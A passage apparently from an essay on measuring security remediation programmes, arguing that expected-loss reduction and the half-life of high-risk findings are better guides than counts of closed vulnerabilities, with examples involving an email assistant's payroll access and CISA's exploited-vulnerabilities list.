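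for every finding whose fix has passed a retest. Suppose the engineers spend January closing 30 minor findings worth $1,000 a year each, and February removing the email assistant's payroll access. January has 30 times as many closed findings. But it removes $30,000 of expected loss a year, while February removes $594,000.

The number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to danger in ordinary software too. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 CVE records assigned in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Like EPSS, the list doesn't cover most prompt injections, and it also omits attacks CISA doesn't know about. Even so, a team that fixed those 200 first would probably prevent more harm than one that fixed a thousand others.

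A manager could make a programme look better by overstating the loss before a fix and understating it afterwards. Someone who isn't responsible for the repairs should therefore set both figures. Total known risk is also a poor measure of the programme's performance, because it rises whenever testers find something, even though the system is no more dangerous than it was the day before.

A measure of time is harder to manipulate. Cyentia Institute recommends the half-life of high-risk findings, the time an organisation takes to resolve half of them. It is 10 days for the best performers and 249 days for the slowest tenth. If each group resolved a constant share of its open findings every day, the best performers would still have about 13% open after 30 days, and the slowest tenth about 92%. The company should calculate its half-life from its records, including findings that are still open,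 rather than from what managers believe. In the survey that accompanied the test data, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but 15% of the people doing the work agreed.
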